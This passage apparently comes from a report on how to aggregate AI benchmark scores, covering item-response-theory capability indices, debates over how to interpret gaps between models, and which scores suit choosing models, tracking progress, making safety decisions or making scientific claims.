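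Harmony can't detect abilities mixed within questions either, because a model may still score the same on every part of the benchmark. Uzunoğlu and colleagues present Harmony as a supplement to the separate scores, and anyone who reports it should print those scores beside it.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho and colleagues apply the two-parameter formula of item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. They estimate a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. Their data contain only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but this is enough because benchmarks with some models in common link the rest. They can therefore compare an old model with a new one even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

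Ho and colleagues accept that no single number fully describes a model, but defend this one because it is simple and works well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explains an average of 81% of the variation in scores. Its errors reflect the specialisation already seen in Claude models, which did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified but worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images.

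The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues against reading much into the size of the gaps between models. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 88% is three units ahead of one that scores 27%. That figure depends on the assumed curve, and another curve might fit the scores equally well but give a different gap. The essay concedes that the choice of curve hardly affects the broad trend, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models.

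The author worries more about how people choose benchmarks. Designers usually write tests that separate the models available at the time. If new tests covered ever narrower ranges of ability, slowing progress could look steady. The formula can correct for this only if every benchmark follows the same curve apart from its position and slope, which the author doubts. Ho and colleagues did relax their assumption about the curve in a further analysis, but the two sides still disagree. Epoch AI tells readers that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, while the author denies that any current measure can support such a claim.

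Both sides agree that the order of models is more reliable, and comparisons between indices support this. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared Epoch AI's index with one built from different benchmarks and found a rank correlation of 0.97 across 118 model versions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, used Epoch AI's index to measure capability gaps, and two of its main results had the same direction on two other scales. Within a single benchmark, a fitted scale may barely change the order. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a test of computer science research and development, ranks AI agents almost identically by a fitted index and by the share of tasks passed.

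The two indices in the study of economic depreciation also show similar rates of progress, 1.16 and 1.24 standard deviations a year. This agreement is weaker evidence that the gaps are real, because both indices could share the distortion the essay describes.

Readers can't tell from this agreement which abilities an index combines. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field, and now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. To limit noise, it calculates a model's index for a field only if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field. Two is a small number, so readers should also look at the benchmarks behind each index.

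### Choosing a score for a purpose

| Purpose | Main score | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | Success on a sample of the intended work, or an average weighted to match it | Subscores for abilities the work may need more of later |
| Tracking progress | A composite index with a stable method | The results on each benchmark, and indices for separate fields |
| Making a safety decision | The strongest result on each dangerous capability, including tasks that combine abilities | Scores for the separate steps, refusals, and the margin of error near any threshold |
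| Making a scientific claim | A narrow task with controls | Control scores, the range across formats, and the results that would have counted against the claim |

As Zhu advises, someone choosing a model should compare models released at about the same time. If no sample of real work is available, they can reweight published subscores to match their needs. A laboratory that used MMLU's own weights could easily pick model A from the example when it needed model B.

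An index is useful for tracking progress only while its method and benchmarks stay comparable. The third-party notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* say that Anthropic used a version of the index to follow progress in its safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. A companion page, *Epoch AI*, says this version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so outsiders can't compare its scores with the public ones.

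An average is a poor basis for a safety decision because strength in one area doesn't make up for danger in another, and because a small change in the average can hide a large change in risk. Suppose an attack takes three steps, and a model succeeds at them 95%, 95% and 20% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the attack 18% of the time. If the next model succeeds at the third step 80% of the time, the average of the three scores rises from 70% to 90%, but the chance of completing the attack quadruples to 72%. The evaluator needs the separate scores to see that one weak step is holding the model back. They also need to test the whole attack to check the estimate made by multiplying those scores.

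Zhu recommends testing a scientific claim that a new benchmark measures something distinct in the same two ways as the benchmarks of paid work. The first test is whether the benchmark forms its own factor after adjusting for release date. The second is whether several factors from the other benchmarks predict it better than a single average does. A benchmark for a new ability might fail the second test only because nothing else in the collection is related to it, so Zhu suggests comparing such a benchmark with something outside the collection. For rule application, that could be how often experienced lawyers agree with the model's conclusions on real disputes when the lawyers supply the rules.
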